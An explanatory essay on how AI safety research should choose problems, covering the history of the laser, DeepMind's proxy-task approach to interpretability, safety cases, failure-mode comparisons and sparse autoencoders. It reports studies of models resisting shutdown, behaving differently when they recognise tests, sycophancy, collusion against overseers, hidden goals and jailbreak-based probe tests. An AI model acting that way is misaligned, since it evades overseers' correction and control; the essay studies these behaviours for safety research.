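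Potts concedes that interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or contributed to the fix. Potts wrote that either would have convinced him, and that he still lacked a success story.

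A candidate appeared soon afterwards. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising the tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team, led by Jack Lindsey, tends to explore freely until it understands a behaviour, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. This is good evidence that curiosity can help with safety, but the team used a fairly simple method to investigate a known problem.

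### The laser as a test case

Potts ends with a list of fields that people once thought irrelevant, including number theory, which later became the basis of modern encryption. A list of successes can't show how they came about, so it helps to look more closely at one case, the laser. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960, and his assistant Irnee D'Haenens soon joked that it was "a solution looking for a problem".

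The physics behind the laser dates to 1916, when Einstein predicted that radiation could stimulate atoms to emit more radiation of the same wavelength. The American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, an online history of the laser, reports that this seemed a theoretical curiosity for decades. Scientists in the 1930s already had the theory and the optical techniques to build a laser, but nothing brought the two together.

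A request from the military eventually did so. According to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, the US armed forces wanted radar that used waves only millimetres long, because the equipment would be small enough for submarines, tanks and missiles. Physicists wanted the same waves to study molecules. The Office of Naval Research pressed Charles Townes of Columbia University and other physicists to find a way to make powerful beams at ever shorter wavelengths. After surveying the existing approaches and finding none that would work, Townes realised in 1951 that molecules could generate the radiation. By 1954 his group had built the maser, a device that does with microwaves what a laser does with light.

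Funders of the laser had uses in mind too. Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone monopoly, expected light to carry far more calls than radio could, and eventually video. The Pentagon's research agency hoped for better communications, targeting and missile defence, and gave $999,000 to a company that had asked for only $300,000 for its laser project. Maiman named five possible applications when he announced his laser to the press.

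Even so, people soon found important uses for the laser that its inventors had not thought of. In *Charles H. Townes*, an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, Townes recalled writing an early paper with a doctor about possible medical uses for lasers. The paper did not mention detached retinas, because Townes had never heard of them and the doctor didn't bring them up. In November 1961 an eye surgeon in New York used a ruby laser to treat a detached retina. A writer for Physics World who researched the period was most surprised by how quickly scientists in various fields began using the laser.

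Ngo's argument explains the gap in Townes's paper well. But before the laser, doctors already knew that retinas become detached and were treating the condition with light from arc lamps. They had a well-defined problem and a baseline, which the physicists did not know about.

The predicted uses of lasers often arrived late or not at all. In 1962 market analysts expected laser radar on the battlefield by 1964 and lasers sending power from the ground to satellites a year later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Today We Use Lasers For Almost Everything* (2017) quotes a 1981 New York Times article that said the laser, then 21 years old, was "finally, very slowly but surely" living up to its billing.

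The case therefore supports a limited version of the defenders' view. No funder could reasonably have required a complete list of the laser's uses in advance, because nobody could have written one. But the Navy did state a problem when it asked for shorter wavelengths, and it could do so without knowing everything people would use them for. Cunningham and colleagues were in a similar position with polysemanticity. A rule requiring only that projects identify a precise technical obstacle would have allowed both.

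David Bau (2025) gave the telescope as a similar example in *In Defense of Curiosity*, his answer to Nanda at a conference workshop. Spectacle-makers had ground lenses to help people read, and the Venetian Senate valued Galileo's improved telescope for spotting ships fifty miles away. Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and discovered the moons of Jupiter. One reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Copernicus, whose proposal sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun had raised a major question before the telescope existed.

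### The instruments nobody remembers

People tell the story of the laser because it succeeded. An instrument that took ten years to build and never found a use rarely appears in popular histories, so famous cases make undirected research look more reliable than it is. The second and third lasers ever built, which used crystals containing uranium and samarium respectively, needed extreme cooling, and neither found a practical application.

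Judging undirected research requires knowing how often it succeeds, but famous examples show only how often successes began that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that undirected research produced half of all breakthroughs but received 80% of the total effort. It would then have produced 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, times the average number of breakthroughs per unit of effort, and directed research 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, times the average. Directed research would have been four times as productive, even though half of the famous examples came from undirected research.

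Defenders have two good replies. First, counting breakthroughs may be misleading, because a single discovery as important as electricity could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. DeepMind's team accepts that basic science might have rarer but larger successes. Second, the historical record also omits ideas that were abandoned because nobody could name a use for them. The Princeton physicist Robert Dicke, who worked towards the maser by a different route, had no specific use in mind for his invention. He recalled struggling to convince RCA, an electronics company he consulted for, that it was important. RCA did patent his ideas, but other inventors may have given up at that point. Nobody has counted either group, so neither side can settle the matter with anecdotes.

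### Where the argument could fail

Defenders of this view argue that researchers can define some problems only after building instruments to study them, and that these instruments take years of work for which nobody can state a use. If so, requiring researchers to define the problem first would block progress.

Detached retinas had been described before the laser was invented, and the Earth's motion before the telescope, so these examples give little support to the idea that problems can be defined only through instruments. Bushnaq's examples and the Othello result support it better. The idea seems true of questions about what happens inside a mind or a network, but much less true of harms that people can describe from the outside, such as a faked research paper.

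The need for years of work is easier to accept. Ten years passed between Townes's idea and the first laser eye operation, even with generous military funding. But this is a problem for anyone who thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon. Bushnaq doesn't expect to finish the science of minds he wants at the current pace, and concludes that humanity should try to buy more time. He hoped that good enough theory would let people align a superintelligence on the first try, and offered LIGO, the detector that first observed gravitational waves, as an example of a complicated machine that had to work the first time. A reader pointed out that it hadn't. The original LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing, but it taught its builders which sources of noise the next version had to overcome. LIGO shows that an instrument can need years of work before it produces results, which is discouraging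 if alignment may not allow a second attempt.

Alignment may also have plenty of undirected research already. DeepMind's team thinks that curiosity-driven work is over-represented relative to its value, at least in interpretability, because many researchers find it the most appealing. The team wants some of this work to continue, though it says the right balance is hard to judge. It suggests that researchers who explore freely should check after a few weeks whether they have found anything that passes a proxy task. Ngo partly shares the concern about interpretability, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much undirected research there should be, and nobody in the exchange offered good figures.

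Even if both premises are true, a rule that problems must be defined first would block only some kinds of progress. Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo called engineering-type approaches, which include much of academic science. Shah expects such work to reduce AI risk substantially, although any part of the field could make things worse. Ngo thinks people need to attempt something more principled before they can count on doing good.

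In the same discussion, Wei Dai agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries and said it had driven most of his own work. But he asked whether it was also "what got humanity into its current mess", since curiosity had been the main force behind AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. If so, unplanned discoveries include the technology that alignment researchers are now trying to make safe. Potts's list of vindicated fields contains a similar case, because he dates the vindication of theoretical physics to the atomic bomb.

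Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field suspended this aim when it turned to scaling up deep learning to get better scores. On this account, the danger came from abandoning curiosity. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact, and proposed checking the history to see whether researchers had held back from deep learning because it gave so little insight into thought. He suspected that they had, but had not looked it up.

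Dai also worries about safety problems that are "illegible", or hard for most people to recognise or understand. If researchers solve only the obvious problems, a company may conclude that its system is ready for release, so useful safety work could do harm. Dai has urged philosophers to make illegible problems clearer to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. He thinks a fast-changing situation requires deliberate thought about consequences, and he doubts that curiosity can replace it.

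### What curiosity can justify

Defending undirected research does not by itself justify the safety claims that people attach to it. Bau separates the two by dividing his laboratory's aims into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. He defends the scientific aim even if there is no practical reason to pursue it. Anyone who promises to catch deceptive models still needs evidence that the method catches them, and the story of Galileo does not provide it.

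Ngo's position is harder to separate in this way. He has said that interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, are roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. That is a prediction about consequences, and his argument from Newton and Darwin can't support it, because if nobody can foresee how a discovery will be used, its safety is unforeseeable too. He would need another reason to expect that understanding AI will help the people trying to control it more than the people trying to make it more powerful.

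Potts defends interpretability without making that prediction, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". If his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he says, he would for now rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

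## The view that techniques may come first but must then pass a test tied to a danger

On this middle view, useful techniques often come before their problems, but a technique doesn't count as safety work until it passes a test connected to a danger. Whether the technique could fail the test matters more than when researchers choose the test. Supporters have proposed testing each research project on a proxy task, listing the conditions in which each technique would fail, and writing a safety case for a whole system.

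### Choosing the test after the discovery

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which sets out the new approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a procedure for single projects. A researcher first chooses a "North Star", a safety goal that would be a real step towards advanced AI going well, such as stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. Because the goal usually concerns future models, the researcher then chooses a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in one current model. The team considers a proxy good if success would change the researcher's mind about progress towards the goal.

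The researcher then tries the simplest methods first. These include rewording the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, training a linear probe, and steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The researcher should design a new method only if these fail. This rule ensures that every new method has a baseline, and it counteracts a bias, which the team admits to sharing, towards intellectually satisfying techniques. Complicated methods also have more room for bugs, and developers are less likely to use them in products. The team points out that the best method for suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort the field had put into sparse autoencoders.

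In exploratory projects, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and only then look for a proxy task that their findings help with. If they find none, they may take one extension, also with a deadline, before dropping the project. This procedure allows solution-first work because researchers may choose a task to suit what they have already found.

It also resembles the behaviour Wentworth complained about, in which a researcher chooses the work and finds a reason for it later. But a researcher can fail a proxy task. Suppose a researcher claims that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction should then make the model answer them, and if the model still refuses, the claim is wrong. Nanda adds that an objective task helps establish that a finding is true, but a true finding may still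 be useless, so the task must also connect to a safety goal.

Choosing the task late leaves more room for luck. If a worthless finding has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one task, a researcher who tries ten independent tasks has about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to confirm it. Reporting all ten attempts would reveal this, and so would repeating the successful test on another model.

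The test is also more convincing if researchers made the finding without the task in mind. The team found signals inside models for whether they knew facts about a particular person or thing. Altering these signals affected whether a model said it didn't know an answer. Many interventions can disrupt that response, so the result alone would prove little. The team took it seriously because they had searched for the signals without reference to refusing to answer.

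### Shutdown resistance as an example

An earlier study by the same team shows how much simple methods can achieve. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down. In its test, a model works through maths problems, running a command to receive each new one, and must submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it is told that requesting the next problem will shut down the machine. If it allows the shutdown, it can't finish the task.

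Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested whether the models resisted shutdown because they couldn't tell which instruction had priority, rather than because they had a survival drive. The team read the written reasoning of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model had advance notice of the shutdown and still failed to comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then changed the instructions and counted how often the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

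| What the model is told | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| To complete the maths task, with no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown message may appear and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it has finished the task | 100% |

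The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted every other action, including saving work or looking through files, as non-compliance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. Studying the internals of such large models would have been expensive, and the team stopped once the simple methods had worked. It concluded that the test was better evidence of accident risk from ambiguous instructions than of models pursuing their own survival.

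The results don't rule out a weak preference for survival. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The models may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in Gemini's reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice and in 89% of those with it, which were fewer.

Palisade agreed that the models were mainly trying to complete their task and said it had never claimed otherwise. But the instruction that eliminated resistance in the team's experiment did not eliminate it in every model Palisade tried. A Palisade researcher added that people can always find prompts that remove a particular behaviour, and that nobody yet knows how to use such examples to explain why models behave as they do.

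A reader of the team's study objected, more fundamentally, that a system that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already following the reasoning that makes shutdown worth avoiding for almost any goal. An instruction can block one result of that reasoning, the reader argued, but developers can't list every such result in a prompt. A team member replied that working out how to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no additional evidence of that tendency. The reader rejected the distinction because the worry had always been that the same simple reasoning would apply to many tasks.

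The team therefore used the simple methods to answer its own question, whether this test revealed a survival drive. The methods couldn't settle the argument with the reader, because the two sides were describing different failure modes. The study also predates the team's written procedure, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't independently test it.

### Comparing where techniques fail

A proxy task tests one project at a time. To find out whether several techniques together cover the known dangers, someone has to assess them all against the same list.

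An early attempt was *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Most earlier work had considered proposals separately and concentrated on outer alignment, which asks whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Hubinger also considered inner alignment, which asks whether training would produce a model that pursues that objective. On the practical side, he asked whether a leading developer could train a system this way without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI.

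Asking the same questions of every proposal revealed problems that its supporters could otherwise overlook. In Hubinger's version of debate, each debater may inspect the other's internals and win by exposing deception. But the second debater must defend a position it may not believe, so a rule against deception would have to allow this. The debaters also need examples to learn what deception looks like, and supplying them seems to require building deceptive models.

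Several proposals also depended on the same safeguards. Three of the eleven include "transparency tools" in their titles, and five include "relaxed adversarial training", in which an overseer estimates the chance of catastrophic behaviour and training lowers that estimate. Hubinger wrote that inner alignment in all five was likely to depend on whether the overseer could consistently push the model away from deception, so the five would probably fail together if it couldn't.

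Dung and Mai studied this problem in October 2025 by comparing seven techniques with seven failure modes. They examined defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances.

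Comparing debate and representation engineering on two failure modes is enough to show the difference. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them to change the model's behaviour. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the two techniques compare as follows.

| Technique | AI systems collude against their overseers | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations |
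|---|---|---|
| Debate | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Representation engineering | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Representation engineering may still work if two debaters collude to mislead the judge, because it doesn't rely on AI systems checking each other. But both techniques may fail at once if good behaviour doesn't carry over from training. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each technique fails 10% of the time, and that half of those failures come from this shared cause. The chance that both fail is then about 5.3%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Adding more techniques with the same weakness could never bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

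Dung and Mai still recommend research on combining these two techniques, because most of their other weaknesses differ. They are more worried about three techniques that fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, constitutional training, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all of the failure modes, so a company that uses all of them may be much less safe than it appears.

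The reliability of such tables depends on the reasoning behind their entries. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it doesn't measure how often techniques fail together. Their summary table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, but they write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. The table format does make the claims specific enough for readers to notice this contradiction. Such tables also can't cover failure modes that nobody has thought of.

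### What a safety case forces people to define

A safety case applies the same kind of scrutiny to a whole system in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a beginner carry out a cyberattack". Evidence might be the model's low scores on hacking exercises. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, which might be that the exercises are easier than real attacks and the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

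People easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published template because it offers only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader has to guess why those results would rule out an attack.

Writing the main claim of a safety case can also show that nobody has defined the problem, because the writer has to state which harms the system is safe from. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous event, which can cause that harm. They define risk as the combination of the harm's probability and its severity. Feakins and colleagues apply these terms to goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong goal. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event once it could cause billions of dollars of damage,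 once deaths are foreseeable, or only if the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. Researchers can work on techniques against misspecified goals for years without answering these questions, but anyone writing a safety case has to answer them at the start.

The British government's AI Security Institute uses safety cases to find such gaps. Its *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) explains that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The institute planned to write detailed sketches anyway, guessing where necessary, because holes are easier to find in a detailed argument than in a general one. In its 2025 research agenda, it proposed turning the holes into well-defined problems and paying specialists from other fields to solve them. It also agreed with part of Wentworth's diagnosis, writing that when people can't tell which problems are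 critical, they turn to ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to study.

One of the problems it found by sketching a case for debate is "eliciting bad contexts", or finding situations in which a model would behave badly. This gives interpretability researchers a specific aim that doesn't require them to reverse-engineer the whole network. A reader who didn't expect debate to work still thought the exercise had produced broadly useful problems. So a case built around a technique can help define problems that matter even if the technique fails.

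Specialists in safety engineering are less impressed with how AI researchers have used safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release and argue that a system is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they base their confidence on decisions made throughout development. A case written only to approve a finished product can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to believe. Writing such a case is similar to adopting a technique and then choosing a convenient proxy task to test it.

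Their alternative begins with the hazards and covers the system's whole life. For example, a model may be able to help make biological weapons because its training text included relevant information. Developers can't remove all such text, so they train the model to refuse, acknowledge that this training is imperfect, add another safeguard, and record the risk that remains. Someone responsible for that risk then decides whether to accept it. Under this procedure, developers would have to define the danger before choosing their techniques.

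Lee and colleagues point out a limit to starting with the hazards. Traditional safety cases rely on known failure modes, but developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may update a model without warning. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases that change as developers learn more. Developers can still start with the hazards they know about before training and add others as they find them, so the two positions are compatible.

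Safety cases themselves have passed few tests of this kind. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an assessment that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The assessment also reports criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

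### When a proxy task stops tracking the danger

Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to improve it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's reasoning openly states that it should lie. The detector could score very well on a test made of such cases and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their proxy could diverge from the real goal, and change the proxy if it does.

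Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports the team's general approach but considers this remedy incomplete. The team doesn't specify when researchers should check, how, or who should be responsible. Amer calls this the central open problem in the framework, because a proxy might stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing.

Existing experiments suggest partial answers. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. The colleagues also had access to documents that included some obviously suspicious ones from the training. As the DeepMind team noted, some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated document search, which might not work on a real model with a hidden goal. People can find this kind of problem by checking how someone succeeded as well as whether they did.

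It also helps to separate the people who set the test from those who must pass it. UK AISI suggests letting one group train misaligned goals into a model using any methods it chooses. A second group would then apply an alignment technique without knowing what the first had done, and would be scored on how much of the bad behaviour remained. This would make it harder to tailor the technique to the test. But the planted goals might be easier to remove than goals that arise on their own, so the test could still be misleading.

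### When scores replace understanding

Another critic of the team's approach thinks the team judges interpretability by two incompatible standards: whether researchers learn something about how a model works, and whether they improve a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Studying a model's internals takes more work than changing only its prompts or training data. If both kinds of method have to compete on the same measure, the critic expects projects to survive because they score well, even if they explain very little.

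The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity. The tool's developers warn that it can describe structure that isn't there. People may find its descriptions useful for monitoring a model, but they can't tell which part of the activity produced a given description.

The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model behaves deceptively can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change. This is a good answer for a single project, and the shutdown study followed that pattern, but the answer doesn't prevent funders or managers from preferring whichever project has the best numbers. The team also accepts that researchers can do valuable work with very incomplete understanding, and the critic fears that working this way will become normal.

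### Whether small results add up

The most ambitious objection is that a long series of modest successes might never solve alignment. Ngo similarly complained that much of the field no longer even aims at a solution. Amer replies that proxy tasks are more valuable to today's researchers because they face a time pressure that Newton didn't, but agrees that losing sight of fundamental progress is a serious concern. Nanda concedes that interpretability is "not a silver bullet" and expects it to help other areas of safety.

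Tables and safety cases make this dispute more precise. Combining partial protections helps less when they share a weakness, as debate and representation engineering do. A safety case may also need several claims to all be true, in which case good results on some can't make up for the failure of another. The debate case by Buhl and colleagues needs four. If four claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%.

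How the team selects projects limits what it can contribute. Nanda describes starting with everything that might help advanced AI go well, then keeping only work that is essential, suits interpretability researchers, and can be done on today's models. Putting importance first partly answers Wentworth's charge that researchers simply work on whatever is easiest to study. But requiring that the work can be done on today's models can still exclude the hardest problems.

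The team acknowledges this and thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models when the available proxy tasks are very poor. Its example is detecting deception in future models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The team considers this problem extremely important but is too unsure what such models will look like to study it productively now. Waiting is reasonable if those models arrive gradually enough to leave time for research before they become dangerous, but otherwise researchers will have waited until it is too late to solve the problem.

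## Sparse autoencoders: did the technique's own measures stand in for safety?

Researchers spent much of 2023 and 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately while using fewer dictionary items at a time. Neither accuracy nor the number of items used measures safety, but improvements would still have mattered if higher-scoring dictionaries were also better at exposing dangerous behaviour. From early 2025, several groups tested dictionaries on tasks that simpler methods can also do.

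### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder describes that list in terms of dictionary items. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as two formulas and a loss. The first formula is the encoder, which calculates how strongly each item is active:

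*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and *f* is a function that replaces negative values with zero. After training, nearly all the numbers in *z* are zero. The decoder then multiplies each active item by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original list:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is one dictionary item, and *c* is another list of offsets. The dictionary has many more items than there are numbers in the list it describes. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 items to describe lists of 2,304 numbers.

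Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over a large amount of text:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original list and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active items' strengths multiplied by a constant, *λ*. Activating an item lowers the sum of the two terms only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose an item with strength 2 would reduce the error by 0.5. If *λ* is 0.1, the item adds 0.2 to the penalty, so the network uses it, but if *λ* is 0.3, it adds 0.6 and the network does better without it. Many newer designs limit the number of active items directly, which creates a similar trade-off.

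The loss does not measure whether the learned features are meaningful. Researchers hope they will be anyway, because if a model combines only a few concepts at a time, the most compact description of its activity should consist of those concepts. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by showing another language model text that activates it and asking for a label.

Researchers often compare dictionaries by explained variance, which is 1 minus the average reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activity. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average activity. The comparison is fair only if the dictionaries use about the same number of active items.

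### From images to language models

Sparse coding began with a precise question about the brain, unrelated to AI safety. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles and positions. They showed that a system that learns to describe natural images with few active components develops components much like those cells.

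In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions by representing each feature as a direction that overlaps slightly with others. This superposition hypothesis gave a precise reason why single neurons are hard to interpret and suggested what a better description would look like, but not what harm would follow from failing to find one.

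Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, published the first papers applying sparse autoencoders to language models in autumn 2023. They studied small models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. They precisely defined the technical obstacle, polysemanticity, but the danger of deception was still only a general worry.

In 2024, researchers scaled the technique up, with Anthropic training dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI training them on GPT-4. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic reported finding items related to deception, bias and dangerous content, but finding such an item doesn't show that it would detect a deceptive model. In an early 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and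 doing more basic science on them as its two main goals. Researchers had hardly changed their description of the danger since 2023, although their measurements had become more precise.

Tests of sparse autoencoders on outside tasks became common in 2025. The best known tested whether a monitor could recognise a harmful request that the user had disguised in a new way. It wasn't based on a full threat model, since it didn't specify who the user was or how bad the harm would be. But it had a baseline and a score, which made it possible for sparse autoencoders to fail.

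### How a dictionary can explain 99% of the variance and miss the danger

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in a model's activity and still lose the information a monitor needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total variance is 100 and that a single direction carries harmful intent, with a value of 10 when a user wants something harmful and 0 otherwise. If 1% of requests are harmful, the variance along this direction is 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, or about 1% of the total.

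Now suppose a dictionary reproduces everything else exactly but has no item for harmful intent. Its best approximation of harmful intent is the average value, 0.1, for every request, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.99/100, or about 99%.

A linear probe on the original activity can separate the two kinds of request perfectly by checking whether the value is above 5. In the reconstruction, the value is 0.1 for every request, so the probe can only guess if nothing else in the activity is related to intent. A second dictionary might keep this direction and lose 5% of the variance elsewhere. The probe would still work perfectly on that dictionary's reconstruction, but anyone choosing by explained variance would pick the first dictionary.

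Training can favour this kind of mistake. When a dictionary can hold only a limited number of items, the loss is lowest if it holds the ones that reduce the average error most. An item for harmful intent would remove an error of about 100 from 1% of requests, lowering the average error by about 1. An item that removes an error of only 4 from half of all requests lowers the average by 2, so the dictionary would include that item instead.

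A dictionary can score well even when the model has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports on dictionaries for two trained image models and, as a control, for models with random weights. Some control dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance, about as much as some dictionaries for trained models. But classifiers based on the controls scored only 0.61 to 0.65 at recognising anatomy, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers that used the trained models' full activity.

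### The harmful-intent study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the test of harmful requests. They wanted a task that people cared about for its own sake, that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and where sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. They reasoned that if the technique would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible.

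The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even when the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A linear probe can use every number in the model's activity, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few dictionary items to learn only the main concepts and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

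The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, validated them on 1,014 and tested them on 3,850. The harmful training requests came from a collection called HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks, including a role-play scenario and a string of characters found by automated search. The final test used different datasets and two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

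The team scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and more than 0.999 on the final test.

Probes on a single dictionary item did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Performance improved quickly with more items, and from about five items the gap was small. With about 20, the probes fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

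The dictionaries had been trained on general text instead of the model's own conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Retraining dictionaries from scratch on chat data worked about equally well.

The dictionaries lacked some of the relevant information altogether. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activity, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With chat data, the second drop was 0.039. These losses are much smaller than the total loss in the invented example, but the larger one occurred on unfamiliar attacks, where a monitor would be needed most.

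Sparse autoencoders had almost no room to win the test, since nothing can score much above 0.999. The team would have found a close result encouraging if the method had reached it in a different way. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, which helped the linear probe.

It is also unclear why the dictionaries did worse. They may have lacked important items or learned them imperfectly, which better training might fix. But "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case a perfect dictionary could fail too. The team said it had become less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

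### The team's verdict on its own research

In response, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result was not enough to justify the change. They were also influenced by other groups' negative results on probing, steering, and removing dangerous knowledge from models. They argued that if the technique were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where it beat simpler methods.

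The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and encouraged work on known flaws. But they suspected that the field had invested too much in them, and recommended far less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

By December 2025 the team was more critical of its earlier work, saying it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity instead of proxy tasks. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make a model's activity interpretable. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how low reconstruction error had to be for a dictionary to be useful, or what a small improvement meant.

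This testimony deserves a lot of weight because the team was criticising its own work. But the team had by then adopted a new approach based on proxy tasks, which gave it some reason to describe the old one unfavourably, so evidence from other tasks is a useful check.

### Probing 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, on questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement followed from another. They asked how much adding sparse autoencoders would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, so they could not choose a sparse autoencoder that had scored well on the test data by luck.

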